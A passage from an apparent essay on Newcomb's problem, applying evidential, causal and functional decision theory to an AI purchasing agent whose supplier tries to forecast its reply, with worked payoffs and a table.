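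Others doubt that anyone could face such a problem. Neal quotes Ahmed as calling Newcomb's problem a "science-fictional situation", even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and concluded that none of them was a real Newcomb problem. Neal thinks that a near-perfect forecast of a human choice is far beyond current technology and may be impossible, since quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it.

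Anyone with the weights can copy a language model exactly, but an ideal Newcomb predictor would also need the model's context. An insider who restores the complete context just before the final decision can come close to that ideal, at least with models whose last step is nearly settled, as GPT-5.6-Terra's was in the medical task. I see no comparable route for someone with the supplier's access.

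The coarse predictor also has a weakness, because group statistics create a Newcomb problem only for someone who doesn't know what the forecast is based on. An agent that has just spent 60 steps collecting information often knows which facts the predictor lacks.

### The supplier's forecast

In the purchasing example, a supplier that doesn't know whether the agent found a good rival quote forecasts "accept" every time and is right in 70% of cases. If the supplier learns the result of the search, it can forecast "reject" for the third of agents that found a good quote and "accept" for the rest. With the earlier acceptance rates of 30% and 90%, it is then right in (1/3) × 0.7 + (2/3) × 0.9 = 83% of cases, and a + b − 1 rises from zero to 0.63. This improvement comes from one fact out of 95,000 tokens, as we would expect from the earlier result on mutual information.

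To turn this into a Newcomb problem, suppose that the supplier forecasts the agent's reply and, if the forecast is "accept", books a $10,000 credit for the manufacturer before the agent replies. The manufacturer keeps the credit whatever the agent does. The agent has the quote of $41.50, and both firms can deliver on time, so rejecting the offer of $42 saves $5,000. The agent knows how the supplier makes its forecasts. The table shows what each decision theory recommends.

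| Basis of the supplier's forecast | Forecast | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rented model with no rival quote | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Knowledge of the quote, and how other firms' agents respond to one | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Reruns of this agent from its full context, right 95% of the time | Depends on the agent | Accept | Reject | Accept |

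In the first two rows, the agent, like the philosophy student, can work out the forecast before it decides, so its decision gives it no evidence about the credit. This is true even in the second row, where the supplier is right 83% of the time across all agents. In the third row, accepting is worth 0.95 × 10,000 = $9,500 to an evidential agent and rejecting is worth 0.05 × 10,000 + 5,000 = $5,500. Causal decision theory still recommends rejecting, unless the agent thinks it may be one of the reruns.

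Even the third arrangement is open to Bob's trick. If the supplier books the credit whenever most of its reruns accept, the manufacturer can set its agent to accept at random 51% of the time. The manufacturer then always gets the credit and saves $5,000 in 49% of cases, for an average of $12,450. The supplier could respond by requiring 95 acceptances in 100 reruns. Nozick ruled out the same trick by stipulating that the opaque box is empty if the predictor expects the chooser to decide at random.

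The supplier has none of these reruns, so its best option is probably to ask the manufacturer. The manufacturer has good reason to show the $41.50 quote, because the supplier may match it and save the manufacturer $5,000. It has equally good reason to hide its $45 price cap, because a supplier that knew the cap could raise its price by $3 a valve and gain $30,000. The supplier should also ask to see the rival's written quote, because the manufacturer would gain by understating it.
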